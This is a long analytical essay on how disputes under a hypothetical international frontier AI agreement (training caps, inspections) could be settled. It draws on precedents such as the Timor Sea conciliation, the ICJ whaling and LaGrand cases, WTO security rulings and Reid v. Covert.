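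The package drew a boundary, parts of which will move once certain fields run dry and Timor-Leste has settled its boundary with Indonesia. The two countries would share the largest field, Greater Sunrise. Timor-Leste would receive 80 per cent of the revenue if the gas went by pipeline to Darwin in Australia, and 70 per cent if it went to Timor-Leste.

The gap between those percentages reflects a factual question that the governments never resolved. In an earlier project, Timor-Leste had received 90 per cent of the direct revenue, but it calculated that Australia had gained 55 per cent of the overall economic benefit because the processing plant was in Darwin. Australia disputed the method. The commission told both governments that it found neither analysis fully convincing, and the governments agreed on a rough adjustment without agreeing on the figures. Governments that disagreed about how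 dangerous a model was could similarly negotiate safeguards without settling the risk estimate.

Timor-Leste and Australia signed the boundary treaty in New York on 6 March 2018. Bankes (2018), commenting on the final report in *When crocodiles and kangaroos dance together, anything is possible*, judged the conciliation exceptionally successful.

It was less successful on the pipeline. The governments had promised to choose a route by 15 December 2017, or by 1 February 2018 at the latest. The licence holders insisted that only Darwin made commercial sense, while Timor-Leste insisted on its own coast. The commission brought in an outside expert, compared the two plans and drafted an agreement for each outcome. The governments still had not chosen a route when the commission issued its report in May 2018. By then, Gusmão had accused the commission of favouring Darwin.

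The commission believed the boundary dispute was ready to be settled. Australia and Timor-Leste were otherwise on good terms, and a deal would let both earn money from the gas. Two governments racing to build the most capable AI would have less to share. Their situation may be closer to the pipeline dispute, where only one plan could be chosen and the two sides did not trust each other's technical evidence.

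### The rest of the record

Conciliation was easier for Iceland and Norway in 1980–81, when both agreed to use it to settle their dispute over the seabed between Iceland and Jan Mayen, a Norwegian island in the Arctic. Each appointed one of its own diplomats to the commission, and Elliot Richardson, a former US attorney general, chaired it. The commission's mandate required unanimity. It examined earlier court decisions on boundaries but thought it inappropriate to discuss them because, as the Permanent Court of Arbitration records, its task was to find terms acceptable to both governments. After consulting geologists, it recommended a shared zone of about 45,000 square kilometres, in which each country could take a quarter share of any oil activity on the other's side. The two governments signed a treaty along those lines within months.

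The first conciliation commissions under the 1965 convention against racial discrimination show what happens with less willing parties. In 2018 Qatar complained about Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and Palestine complained about Israel. Under that convention, a committee of experts first decides whether it can deal with the complaint. Its chairman then appoints five conciliators whom both sides accept. If the two sides cannot agree within three months, the committee elects the missing conciliators from its own members, so a hostile state cannot block the commission by rejecting every name. Qatar's cases ended after the Gulf states reconciled in January 2021. In Palestine's case, Israel declined to take part, so the commission could make findings but could not conciliate. It reported in 2024, about six years after the complaint.

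The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), whose 57 members include the United States and Russia, made conciliation easy to obtain, but there has been little demand for it. Its Court of Conciliation and Arbitration opened in Geneva in 1995. The OSCE's *History and mandate* describes the court as a roster of conciliators and arbitrators, from which it forms a panel when a dispute arrives. Any party to the court's convention can start a conciliation against any other party, at modest cost. By 2023, 34 states had ratified the convention but the court had not yet heard a case, according to the OSCE Parliamentary Assembly's *Leaders of the OSCE Court brief PA President, Secretary General and Vice-Chair*.

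The United States, Russia and Britain never joined the court, which partly explains its lack of cases. But Slovenia and Croatia both joined, and they still took their border dispute to a separate arbitration. States have rarely used conciliation in general, either. They put it into some 200 treaties between the world wars, but by the usual count they had used it in fewer than twenty disputes by the end of the century.

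The OSCE court's empty docket offers little support for either side. Supporters can answer that the prospect of conciliation might push states to settle before anyone starts it, which could be true of some treaties. But the docket would also be empty if states simply ignored the procedure.

### Combining conciliation with a court

Treaties combine conciliation and courts in different ways. One way is to require conciliation first. A state that has accepted OSCE arbitration in advance can be taken to arbitration only once thirty days have passed since a conciliation commission reported. The conciliators may settle the dispute, or at least reduce it to one or two questions for the arbitrators. But each side may treat conciliation as a rehearsal and offer nothing that could weaken its later case. The Timor Sea rule, which bars the use in court of statements a party made during conciliation,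 would reduce this risk.

Conciliation can also serve as the fallback for disputes that states will not let judges decide, as it does for sea boundaries. The 1992 UN climate convention works in much the same way. Governments may accept arbitration or the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice in advance, but very few have. If the parties have not accepted the same binding procedure, either can demand conciliation once a dispute has lasted twelve months, and both must consider the commission's recommendations in good faith.

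A frontier AI agreement could send most disputes to a court and leave those involving military secrets to conciliators. Governments would then be tempted to describe their data centres as military to avoid the court. Someone other than the accused state would have to decide whether the label was genuine, and a conciliation commission could do so if it had the power to rule on its own jurisdiction.

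The racial discrimination convention offers both court and conciliation. In Ukraine's case against Russia, the International Court of Justice held in 2019 that a state may come to the Court after negotiations fail, without first using the convention's own complaint procedure. Qatar used both procedures against the United Arab Emirates and received conflicting answers. The expert committee accepted that the convention could cover discrimination based on a person's current nationality, but in 2021 the Court ruled that it did not. If two bodies could rule on whether later training counts towards a cap, each government would go to the one it expected to agree with it, so the AI agreement would need to specify whose reading prevails.

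Recent treaties tend to leave the parties a choice. The WHO Pandemic Agreement, which the World Health Assembly adopted in May 2025, lists good offices, mediation and conciliation as options, but one party cannot force another into conciliation. The treaty on the high seas that came into force in January 2026 adopts the whole dispute system of the Law of the Sea Convention, including the conciliation procedures in Annex V. It also lets parties refer technical disputes to a panel of experts. Such a panel would be a sensible way to deal with a disagreement over how many FLOP a training run used.

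An expert panel would still need access to the hardware, and Annex V gives conciliators no right of entry. Under the UN's 1997 convention on shared rivers, a state can demand a fact-finding commission six months after asking for negotiations, and the other state must let the commission onto its territory to inspect relevant plant and equipment. If conciliators under a frontier AI agreement had the same right, they could check a government's claims about its chips. A government with something to hide would find such inspections much harder to accept than ordinary conciliation.

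### The mediation organisation in Hong Kong

China has promoted a different institution. Thirty-three states, most of them developing countries, signed a convention in Hong Kong in May 2025 to create the International Organization for Mediation. The United States did not sign. The convention took effect that August, and the organisation opened in October. It can help with disputes between states, between a state and a foreign company, and between private businesses, but only if both sides agree, and it cannot impose a result.

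Unlike a conciliator, a mediator does not have to investigate the facts or write a report on who is right. A government also cannot start a mediation in Hong Kong on its own, so the organisation could not provide a compulsory step unless the AI agreement obliged the parties to go there. China might be more comfortable with mediation there than with a court in The Hague, but the United States would probably doubt the organisation's neutrality for the same reason.

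### Using conciliation to stall

Critics worry most that a state will use conciliation to stall. Without breaking the conciliation rules, a government whose developer is halfway through an illegal training run could appoint its conciliators late, challenge the commission's competence, ask for more time and finally reject the report, by which point the run would be over. Even in the Timor Sea case, where both governments took part throughout, the commission ruled on its competence 161 days after Timor-Leste's notice and could only then turn to the boundary.

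The accused would not be fully protected during conciliation. As with a council hearing, the accuser would probably not have to suspend its countermeasures, so it could keep withholding chips.

A treaty could limit stalling by setting shorter deadlines, such as a few days to appoint conciliators from a standing list and a few weeks for the report. But deadlines that short might also end a conciliation that was about to succeed. The Timor Sea commission was convinced that the governments would not have reached a deal by its original deadline of June 2017. It came to see the twelve-month limit as a safeguard against dragging out a hopeless conciliation, and warned that a promising one would probably need longer.

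Another remedy is to publish the report, so that a state which rejects reasonable terms has to do so in public. Under the racial discrimination convention, the report goes to every party. But publication reduces the secrecy that makes governments willing to talk. The Timor Sea commission expected each side to hold back if its documents might reach the other side or the press, so it showed both governments a draft and invited them to request deletions. Conciliators in an AI dispute could publish their conclusions and keep the evidence confidential, although other countries would then have to take the conclusions on trust. A government that refuses to take part, as Israel did, has presumably decided that it can tolerate the criticism.

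A pause would do more, because it would remove the benefit of delay. The Timor Sea commission asked both governments not to change the situation at sea while it worked, and Australia withdrew the disputed exploration area. These steps were voluntary, but a frontier AI agreement could require the developer to stop the disputed run when conciliation began, with inspectors monitoring the chips until the commission reported.

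An automatic pause would create the opposite problem, because a government could halt a rival's best laboratory by filing a weak complaint. The commission would need the power to review the evidence quickly and lift the pause if the complaint seemed baseless. Some governments would object that they had chosen conciliation to avoid binding decisions like this one. But Australia stayed and negotiated a treaty after losing the ruling on competence, which was also binding.

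## The case for courts and arbitration

A state that rejects a conciliation report breaks no rule, and a state with a veto can stop a council from ruling against it. Supporters of courts and arbitration want someone neither side controls to decide the dispute.

The argument for courts is strongest for countries with little power. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, India would have no vote on whether inspectors entered one of its laboratories. In a court, India would have as much time to argue as the United States, and the judges would have to explain in writing why it won or lost. Small countries have won this way, as Nicaragua did in 1986 when the International Court of Justice ruled against the United States over American support for the Contra rebels and the mining of Nicaraguan harbours. The United States refused to comply. Research on the Court's votes suggests that judges tend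 to favour their own countries, but one or two votes seldom decide a case before 15 judges.

Courts should also keep the meaning of a term stable. A council might count later training towards the cap when a Chinese developer is accused in March, then ignore it for an American developer in June as part of a deal on chips. Judges who did that would have to explain the difference in public. They would read the cap according to its ordinary meaning, context and purpose, as the Vienna Convention requires. The cap exists to limit what models can do, which is a reason to count later training. But if the negotiators had considered and dropped a proposal to count it, that would be a reason to leave it out. Either way, other developers would know whether later training counts.

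Finally, a court can restrain the accuser. Once the breach has stopped and the dispute is before a court, the accuser must suspend its countermeasures. The judges can also rule that the countermeasures went too far.

### Taking a case to the International Court of Justice

The simplest route to the Court would be a compromissory clause covering any dispute about the agreement's meaning or application. To bring a case, a government would file an application, both sides would submit written arguments, and the judges would hold hearings and vote. If the accused state disputed the Court's jurisdiction, the judges would decide that too.

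Without such a clause, a special agreement might work for an honest disagreement over which computation counts, but a government hiding a data centre would have little reason to sign one. Standing declarations can bring an unwilling state to court if both sides have filed them. Australia relied on them in 2010 to sue Japan over whaling in the Antarctic.

The whaling case is a useful precedent for a cap on training. The 1946 whaling convention lets a government permit the killing of whales for scientific research, and Japan said its programme was research. The judges compared the programme's design with its stated aims. They noted that Japan had killed about 3,600 minke whales since 2005 but could point to only two peer-reviewed papers from the programme. Those papers used data from nine whales and did not relate to the programme's objectives. In 2014 the judges ruled by 12 votes to 4 that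 the programme was not for scientific research, and ordered Japan to revoke the permits. If a frontier AI agreement exempted safety research, judges could similarly ask whether the size of a suspicious training run made sense for the research the developer described.

The Court can declare that a state broke a treaty, order it to stop, and require it to undo the damage or pay compensation. In an AI case it could presumably order a government to end a training run or have the resulting model deleted. The judgment would bind the government, which would then have to make the company obey.

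Strictly, a judgment binds only the states in the case, and only for that case. But when a dispute is about the meaning of a multilateral treaty, the Court notifies the other parties, and any of them may intervene, as New Zealand did in the whaling case. An intervening state is bound by the Court's reading of the treaty, so a dispute between two parties to a frontier AI agreement could settle the meaning of "training" for many other parties.

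### Orders before the judgment

The whaling case took almost four years, long enough for a developer to train and release several generations of models. The Court's power to order provisional measures at the start of a case would therefore matter a great deal.

For decades lawyers disagreed about whether states had to obey these orders. Article 41 of the Court's Statute empowers the Court to "indicate" measures, and then refers to "measures suggested", which *Provisional Measures by the ICJ* (2002) describes as even weaker language. States often disregarded the orders. *Thou Shalt not Violate Provisional Measures* (2001) gives examples from 1951 to 1993, including the case over the American hostages in Tehran.

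The Court settled the question in a case about two German brothers, Karl and Walter LaGrand, whom Arizona had sentenced to death. The authorities had not promptly told them of their right to contact a German consulate. Arizona executed Karl in February 1999. Germany filed its case on 2 March, the day before Walter was due to be executed, according to *International Law Reports, Volume 134*. Germany did not need new American consent because both countries had already joined an optional protocol to the treaty on consular relations, which gave the Court jurisdiction, according to the International Court of Justice's judgment in *LaGrand (Germany v. United States of America)* (2001).

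Within a day and without a hearing, the Court ordered the United States to take all measures at its disposal to keep Walter LaGrand alive until it had decided the case. Arizona executed him the same day (UN News, *World Court finds US breached obligations to Germany in LaGrand brothers case*, 2001).

Two years later the judges found that the United States had broken both the consular treaty and the order. It was the first time the Court had held that such orders are legally binding, according to the International Court of Justice's press release *The Court finds that the United States has breached its obligations* (2001). The English and French texts of Article 41 of the Statute differ in strength, so the judges turned to the Statute's purpose. The Court exists to settle disputes by binding decisions, and it could not do that if one side were free to destroy the subject of the dispute during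 the case.

A state that disobeys an order therefore commits a separate breach, even if it later wins the main argument. To obtain an order against a training run, the complaining state would have to show that:

- the Court appears to have jurisdiction;
- the right it claims is at least plausible, and the order it wants would protect that right;
- it faces an urgent risk of irreparable harm before the judgment.

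The last condition might be the easiest to meet, because a developer could copy a finished model to other data centres and a judge could never be sure of recovering every copy. But the complaining state would still need some evidence that the training run existed.

Besides pausing the run, the order could require the government to keep the data centre's chip logs. The Court made a similar order in 2020 in the Gambia's genocide case against Myanmar, when it told Myanmar to preserve evidence and report regularly on its compliance. Even if a government refused to pause the run, it would commit a further breach by erasing the logs.

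### Asking for an advisory opinion

The treaty's staff may need to know what a rule means even when no government wants to sue. The International Court of Justice can give an advisory opinion, but only certain bodies may ask for one. The UN General Assembly and Security Council can ask about any legal question. Other UN organs and specialised agencies need the General Assembly's authorisation and can ask only about legal questions within the scope of their work. In 1996 the Court refused to answer the World Health Organization's question about the legality of using nuclear weapons, because it considered the question outside the organisation's remit.

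A new AI body would not automatically have the right to request opinions. The Chemical Weapons Convention empowers its conference and its executive council to request them, subject to authorisation from the General Assembly. A frontier AI agreement could copy this, and might allow requests by majority vote so that the state whose conduct raised the question could not block them.

The International Labour Organization used the procedure in 2023. Its employer and worker members had argued for over a decade about whether a 1948 convention on freedom of association protects the right to strike, and its governing body put the question to the Court. An AI council deadlocked over whether later training counts towards the cap could do the same.

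Advisory opinions are not binding, but a treaty can give them more force. Under the 1946 convention on the UN's privileges and immunities, an opinion from the International Court of Justice is decisive in disputes between the UN and a member state. States that would not accept a binding opinion might still find a non-binding one helpful, since it would let them change their position without admitting a violation.

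### Arbitrators or a specialised tribunal

Governments that distrust the judges in The Hague could choose arbitrators instead. They could appoint people who understand chips and hold the necessary security clearances, and keep the hearings private. The main practical problem is that a tribunal does not exist until someone appoints it. Under the Law of the Sea Convention, each side appoints one member of a five-person tribunal, and if the two governments cannot agree on the other three, the president of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea in Hamburg normally appoints them. The Hamburg tribunal can also order provisional measures while the parties are still choosing. In 2013, before the arbitrators were in place, it ordered Russia to release a Greenpeace ship and its crew on payment of a bond.

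Arbitration is less consistent because different people decide each case. After Argentina's financial collapse in 2001, American investors sued it under the same treaty over much the same emergency measures. One tribunal held in 2005 that the crisis did not excuse Argentina, but another held in 2006 that it did, for about sixteen months. Two arbitrations over the meaning of a training cap could also conflict, and a government would then follow whichever award it preferred.

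A permanent AI tribunal would avoid this and could build up technical knowledge. The closest model is the Hamburg tribunal's chamber for disputes over deep-sea mining. The International Seabed Authority, a treaty organisation, can ask the chamber for an opinion, and in 2010 it asked what a government must do about a private mining company that it sponsors. The chamber answered in nine months, advising that the government must make serious efforts to secure the company's good behaviour through laws and supervision, but does not guarantee it. Almost the same question would arise about a government whose AI developer broke a training cap.

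AI proposals contain little detail about such a tribunal:

- *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation* (2022) suggests a specialised agency with its own monitoring and an adjudication body, which could also hear disputes between member states. National courts would deal with companies, and a case would reach the international level only if a state was suspected of breaking the rules or failing to protect people.
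- Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, propose a safety protocol that could include "an adjudication mechanism to settle disputes", alongside a political council, a scientific commission, a regulatory agency and a joint laboratory.
- *A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan by Andrea Miotti and three co-authors, would create international institutions to stop controls on AI from collapsing under rivalry between states. The authors' published summary does not mention a tribunal or explain who would judge a state accused of cheating.

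This lack of detail is common. Villalobos and Maas observe in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* that most proposals for AI institutions omit detailed treaty design and rely on fairly light analogies with existing bodies. The founders of a tribunal would have to decide who appoints the judges, whether losing states can appeal, and who has to prove what.

The burden of proof could decide many cases. Scholefield and colleagues report that some researchers assume policymakers must prove a model dangerous, while others want the developer to provide evidence that it is safe. If the tests were inconclusive, the accused state would win under the first approach and lose under the second. States should settle which approach applies before a tribunal hears its first case.

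### The World Trade Organization as a test

The best evidence on compulsory courts comes from the World Trade Organization (WTO). Every member accepts its dispute system on joining, including the United States and China, which have each brought more than a dozen complaints against the other. A case runs as follows:

1. The complaining government asks for consultations. If these fail after 60 days, it can request a panel, usually of three people.
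2. The panel hears both sides and decides whether the accused government broke the trade rules.
3. Either side can appeal on points of law to the Appellate Body, a standing group of seven, three of whom hear each appeal.
4. The members adopt the ruling unless they all agree to reject it. Since the winner is one of them, this almost never happens.
5. If the loser does not comply, the winner can ask for permission to retaliate. Arbitrators set the limit if the two governments disagree about the amount.

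The WTO's dispute system did restrain punishment. Members may not decide for themselves that another member has broken the rules and then retaliate under the trade agreements. After winning a case against European rules on banana imports, the United States sought in 1999 to impose sanctions on $520 million of trade a year. The arbitrators allowed $191.4 million. The draft by Scher and colleagues gives no outsider this power over a state that takes Protective Actions.

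Small countries could win cases too, but they struggled to enforce the rulings. Antigua and Barbuda, with fewer than 100,000 people, successfully challenged American restrictions on online gambling. In 2007 arbitrators allowed it to retaliate by up to $21 million a year, an amount the United States could easily ignore.

The appeal stage stopped working in December 2019, when the terms of two of the Appellate Body's last three members ended. An appeal needed three members, and the United States had been blocking appointments, which required consensus, for more than two years. American officials complained that the Appellate Body missed its 90-day deadline, treated its own rulings as precedent, and created obligations governments had never agreed to, especially by limiting duties on unfairly cheap imports. Other governments shared some of these complaints, but most wanted to fill the seats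 while they discussed reforms.

Panels still issue rulings, but a losing government can appeal to a body that has no members to hear the case. This blocks the ruling indefinitely, because member governments cannot adopt it until the appeal is over. Governments have filed such appeals in around thirty cases.

In 2020 the European Union, China and others created an interim arrangement that replaces the missing appeals at the World Trade Organization (WTO) with arbitration. Its participants agree in advance that three arbitrators from a pool of ten will hear any appeal between them, normally within 90 days. By mid-2025 it covered 57 WTO members, including Japan and Britain but not the United States or India. It had produced two awards by then. In one, in July 2025, the arbitrators ruled largely for the European Union in a dispute over Chinese court orders that stopped patent owners from suing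 abroad. China had consented to the process without knowing whether it would win, which is some evidence that it will accept binding decisions on technology outside its most sensitive security interests.

The WTO's compulsory system for settling disputes lasted only until a powerful member turned against it, as critics of courts can reasonably point out, but two features made it easier to disable. One government could block all appointments, so a frontier AI agreement should let a majority choose the judges and keep them in office until they are replaced. WTO members also found it almost impossible to correct a ruling they disliked, because in practice they amend or reinterpret trade rules by consensus. An AI council that could easily amend its treaty could respond to an unpopular judgment by changing the rules instead of disabling the court. The amendments would need to apply only to future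 cases, or a powerful state that lost in court could have the council reverse the result.

### Who decides what counts as national security

The WTO's rules also contain a security exception, Article XXI of the 1947 trade agreement. It lets a government take action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in certain circumstances, including war or another emergency in international relations. For decades, the United States argued that each government alone decides when the exception applies, which would let any government defeat a case by invoking security.

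*Russia – Traffic in Transit* (2019) was the first WTO ruling on whether a panel can review a measure that a government justifies on security grounds. Ukraine had complained that Russia was restricting Ukrainian goods travelling by road and rail to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. Russia argued that the panel could not examine a security measure, but the panel disagreed. It held that judges decide objectively whether an emergency exists, and that an emergency must involve something like armed conflict, acute tension or general instability in or around a state. The government can largely define its own security interests and choose its response, but it must act in good faith, and the measure must have a plausible connection to the emergency. Russia won under this test because its relations with Ukraine clearly amounted to such an emergency.

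A 2020 case against Saudi Arabia showed that a government could fail the test. Saudi Arabia had cut relations with Qatar, and the panel accepted that this was an emergency. But it still ruled against Saudi Arabia for not prosecuting a pirate broadcaster that was stealing a Qatari company's programmes, because the piracy had no plausible connection with Saudi security.

The United States lost under the same approach. In 2018 it imposed tariffs of 25 per cent on steel and 10 per cent on aluminium, claiming that imports threatened the industries on which its defence relied. China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey complained. In December 2022 WTO panels held that a worldwide surplus of metal was not an emergency in international relations. The United States replied that it would not let them judge its essential security, and appealed to the Appellate Body, which had no members. That same month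 China complained about American controls on chip exports. The United States again called the matter one of national security, and the case appears not to have gone beyond consultations.

A security exception would be even more dangerous in a frontier AI agreement, since governments would probably regard almost every large training run as a security matter. Under the Russian test, a government that exceeded the cap during a war might well be excused, but one that exceeded it because a rival's companies were ahead probably would not. Commercial competition looks more like the steel surplus than the conflict in Ukraine.

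Drafters could make the exception more or less open to review. In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice gave weight to the absence of the words "it considers" from the treaty's security clause, which meant that judges decided what was necessary. Even where a treaty contains such words, a state must use them in good faith, as the Court held in Djibouti's case against France in 2008. The safest choice might be to have no exception to the cap. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons without a security exception, but lets a state withdraw on 90 days' notice if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. Under a similar rule, a government that wanted to train above the cap for security reasons would have to leave openly, and the others would have some time to respond.

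### Who could bring a claim

A state can normally sue only if another state has harmed it, but an illegal training run might not have harmed anyone yet. The International Court of Justice has relaxed this requirement for treaties that protect a shared interest. In 2022 it allowed the Gambia to proceed against Myanmar under the Genocide Convention, although the Gambia had suffered no special injury. A cap meant to protect everyone from dangerous AI would probably qualify, but the drafters could remove the doubt by giving every party the right to sue.

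The treaty's own organisation would often know more about a suspected breach than any single government, and it would have less diplomatic reason to stay silent. It could not sue in the International Court of Justice, where only states can be parties, but a specialised tribunal could allow it to bring cases. The deep-sea mining chamber in Hamburg is open to the International Seabed Authority and to mining companies in certain disputes, and the European Commission regularly takes EU member states to the EU's court.

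Companies can bring their own claims through investment arbitration. Thousands of treaties protect foreign investors against expropriation without compensation and against unfair treatment, and many let investors take the host government to arbitration without their own government's help. The arbitrators usually award money and leave the law in place. If Singapore closed an American company's large data centre to comply with a frontier AI agreement, the company could claim compensation under the 2003 trade agreement between Singapore and the United States. An American company could not bring such a claim against the United States, and the United States and China have no investment treaty with each other.

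The sums could be large. The Swedish company Vattenfall took Germany to arbitration after the government decided, following the Fukushima accident in 2011, to close the country's nuclear power stations earlier than planned. In 2021 Germany agreed to pay Vattenfall about €1.4 billion in a settlement that also ended related cases in German courts. But governments often win when they regulate for safety. In 2016 a tribunal rejected Philip Morris's claim against Uruguay over tobacco packaging because it considered the rules a legitimate way to protect public health.

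Arbitrators have also judged security claims in investment disputes. India cancelled a satellite contract in 2011, arguing that its armed forces needed the radio spectrum. In 2016 a tribunal accepted this argument for 60 per cent of the spectrum and held that India had unlawfully expropriated investors' interests in the rest. A company might similarly persuade arbitrators that a government had shut down more chips than the AI agreement required.

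The risk of such claims could make smaller governments slow to enforce the cap. The parties could agree to bar their investors from bringing claims over measures the agreement requires. The CPTPP, a Pacific trade pact, already lets governments block investment claims over tobacco controls. A similar exclusion for AI would leave companies with only domestic courts, so the parties might want to combine it with a fund to compensate owners who bought their chips lawfully.

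### The Cybercrime Convention's two-step clause

The UN Cybercrime Convention, adopted by the General Assembly in December 2024, is a recent example of what a broad group of states will accept. Under Article 63, governments must first try to settle a dispute by negotiation or other peaceful means. If that does not succeed within a reasonable time, either side can demand arbitration. If they cannot agree within six months of the request on how to organise it, either can take the dispute to the International Court of Justice.

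This prevents a government from avoiding judgment by arguing indefinitely about the choice of arbitrators. But six months is far too long when the dispute is about a training run. A frontier AI agreement could shorten the period to a few weeks and let the complaining state ask the Court for provisional measures on the day it requests arbitration.

The larger weakness is that a state can opt out of the arbitration and court provisions by declaring, when it joins the convention, that they do not bind it. It then loses the right to use them against others, but it can withdraw the declaration at any time. The United States and China both used a similar opt-out in the UN's 2003 convention against corruption. If they did the same in a frontier AI agreement, other parties could still take each other to court, but not the two countries whose companies are most likely to train a model above the cap.

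## Whether a treaty or a constitution prevails

Suppose the United States joins a frontier AI agreement, and inspectors ask to enter a private laboratory that may have trained a model above the cap. The company goes to a federal judge, who rules that the Constitution requires a warrant and that the inspectors have too little evidence to get one. The president wants to let the inspectors in but cannot overrule the judge. China accuses the United States of a breach, and the US government replies that its Constitution prevented it from complying.

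An international tribunal would almost certainly agree with China, but American appeal judges would probably support their colleague if they thought he had read the Constitution correctly.

### The case for the treaty

The other parties to a treaty have usually complied with it already. Under a cap, Chinese developers would have given up models they could have built because American developers had promised to do the same. If the US constitution could excuse the United States, a single judge could cancel the promise China had relied on. The American government would also have been better placed to foresee the conflict, since it knows its own constitution and could have consulted its lawyers before ratifying. And a government that controlled the amendment process could exempt itself from any duty it found inconvenient.

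Article 27 of the Vienna Convention rules out internal law as an excuse for breaking a treaty, a principle about a century older than the Convention. During the American Civil War, a shipyard in neutral Britain built the *Alabama* for the Confederacy, and the ship captured or destroyed more than 60 Union merchant vessels. The United States claimed compensation before five arbitrators in Geneva. Britain argued, among other things, that its officials had done what British law allowed. In September 1872 the arbitrators held that weak laws did not excuse a lack of due diligence, and awarded the United States $15.5 million in gold. A government whose AI developer broke the cap might well argue, as Britain did, that no statute empowered it to stop a private company.

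The predecessor of the International Court of Justice applied the principle to constitutions in 1932. Poland had complained about the treatment of Polish nationals in the Free City of Danzig (now Gdańsk) and wanted to rely on Danzig's constitution. The judges advised that Poland could rely only on international law and on what Danzig had promised by treaty. They added that, conversely, a state cannot use its own constitution to escape its obligations to another state. Under a frontier AI agreement, China could not base a complaint on an American agency having exceeded its powers under American law. Nor could the United States defend itself by showing that the agency had stayed within those powers.

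The clearest modern test was a dispute over the UN's headquarters in New York. The Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO) had kept an observer mission there since 1974. In December 1987 Congress passed a law that banned PLO offices anywhere in the United States. The UN Secretary-General argued that closing the mission would violate the 1947 agreement under which the United States hosts the UN, and asked for arbitration, as the agreement allowed. According to the International Court of Justice's *Headquarters Agreement (Advisory Opinion)* (1988), the United States replied that it had to close the mission "irrespective of any obligations" under the agreement, so arbitration would serve no useful purpose. A Justice Department official told reporters that the new law had superseded the agreement wherever the two conflicted.

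The United States relied on its own law to justify the closure and never claimed that the agreement allowed it. It later also argued that arbitration was premature while the matter was before an American court. The General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether the United States had to arbitrate. In *Applicability of the Obligation to Arbitrate* (1988), the judges unanimously advised that it did, reasoning that a dispute still exists when a state declines to defend its conduct under international law. They also repeated that international law prevails over domestic law, a principle they traced back to the *Alabama* award.

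The arbitration never took place. In June 1988 a federal judge in New York held that Congress had not clearly shown an intention to override the 1947 agreement, so the ban did not cover the mission. The government did not appeal, and the mission stayed open.

### The exception for treaties that a government had no power to make

Article 46 of the Convention sets out the one exception to Article 27. Trans-Lex's *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969* (1969) lets a state escape a treaty on the ground that joining it violated the state's own law only if the violation was "manifest" and concerned a fundamentally important rule about competence to conclude treaties. A violation is manifest if it would be obvious to any state acting normally and in good faith.

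Nigeria tried to use this exception against Cameroon. In 1975 the two heads of state signed a declaration that extended their countries' sea boundary. Nigeria later argued that it was not bound because its ruling Supreme Military Council had never approved the declaration. In 2002 the International Court of Justice accepted that rules about who may sign treaties are fundamentally important. But it held that a limit on a head of state's powers is not manifest unless the state has at least publicised it properly, because other governments are entitled to assume that a head of state can bind the country. The Court also held that Cameroon had no general duty to keep up with Nigerian constitutional law. In 2017 it rejected a similar argument from Somalia, whose parliament had voted against a memorandum that a Somali minister signed with Kenya.

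The Nigerian case also showed that a government can sometimes comply with a judgment despite its constitution. The International Court of Justice's *Land and Maritime Boundary between Cameroon and Nigeria* (2002) required Nigeria to withdraw from the Bakassi Peninsula, which the Nigerian constitution lists as part of the country. The government at first cited the constitution as a reason to resist, but it withdrew its troops in 2006 and completed the handover in 2008.

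Article 46 would rarely help a state escape a frontier AI agreement. The US Constitution requires the consent of two-thirds of the senators present for a treaty, but presidents conclude most international agreements without that vote, and American lawyers disagree about when they may. If a president accepted a cap on training by executive agreement, a successor could argue that the agreement had needed the Senate's consent. A foreign government could reply that any violation was not obvious, since American lawyers themselves disagree about the rule.

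Article 46 also concerns how a state makes treaties. If the Senate had properly approved a treaty that allowed inspections without a warrant, the objection would be to the treaty's content rather than to how it was approved. Some lawyers would stretch the article to cover content too. The International Court of Justice has never released a state from a treaty on either ground.

### The case for the constitution

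The opposing argument is that a government gets its power from its people and cannot expand that power by treaty. Roland, in a commentary on *Reid v. Covert*, compares officials to agents who act for the people. An agent cannot gain powers over a client by signing a contract with someone else's agent. On this view, if voters have forbidden their government to search homes without a warrant, a foreign government cannot give it permission. Roland is a campaigner rather than a neutral scholar, but his comparison captures the argument well.

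*Reid v. Covert* is the leading American case. Clarice Covert killed her husband, an Air Force sergeant, while he was serving in Britain, and a US military court sentenced her to life in prison, as Gillman, Graber and Whittington recount in *American Constitutionalism*. Military courts do not provide the jury trial that the Constitution guarantees civilians. The US government relied partly on an agreement with Britain that allowed American military courts to try soldiers and their families.

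In *Reid v. Covert* (1957), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the military could not try soldiers' civilian dependants for capital crimes in peacetime, reversing on rehearing its own 1956 decision against Covert. Justice Hugo Black, writing for four of the eight justices who took part, reasoned that no agreement with a foreign country can free Congress or the president from the Constitution's limits. Otherwise the president and the Senate could in effect rewrite the Bill of Rights by treaty, without the amendment procedure or the states' consent.

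Two more justices agreed only on narrower grounds, so Black's opinion did not have a majority at the time. The Court endorsed his reasoning in 1988, when it struck down a ban on hostile signs near embassies in Washington. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, also treats it as settled that neither a statute nor a treaty can override specific constitutional guarantees.

Judges have a further reason to put the constitution first, because their authority comes from it. If a judge in California concluded that the Constitution forbade letting the inspectors in but let them in anyway, she would be using authority that the Constitution had not given her. The treaty could not give her that authority either, because it did not appoint her.

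The constitutional argument is stronger when an outside body can change the rules after a state has joined. The draft by Scher and colleagues allows the United States and China to add duties by amendment, and an Indian judge would have more reason to resist such a duty than one in the text India accepted.

### A binding judgment that did not bind Texas

José Ernesto Medellín, a Mexican who had lived in the United States since early childhood, took part in the murder of two teenage girls in Houston in June 1993. He confessed within three hours of his arrest. As with the LaGrand brothers, the authorities did not tell him of his right to consular help. His lawyers first raised the point after his trial and appeal, and the Texas courts held that this was too late.

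Mexico took the United States to the International Court of Justice over Medellín and other prisoners. In its *Avena* judgment of 2004, the Court found that the United States had failed to inform 51 Mexicans of their rights and required it to review their convictions and sentences, "by means of its own choosing", regardless of state rules about late claims. On 28 February 2005 President George W. Bush announced that state courts would give effect to the judgment. A week later his government gave notice that it was leaving the optional protocol on consular disputes, under which both Germany and Mexico had sued.

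The Texas courts refused to reopen the case, and the U.S. Supreme Court upheld their refusal by six votes to three in *Medellin v. Texas* (2008). Nobody disputed that *Avena* bound the United States internationally. The justices had to decide whether it was also domestic law that Texas judges had to apply.

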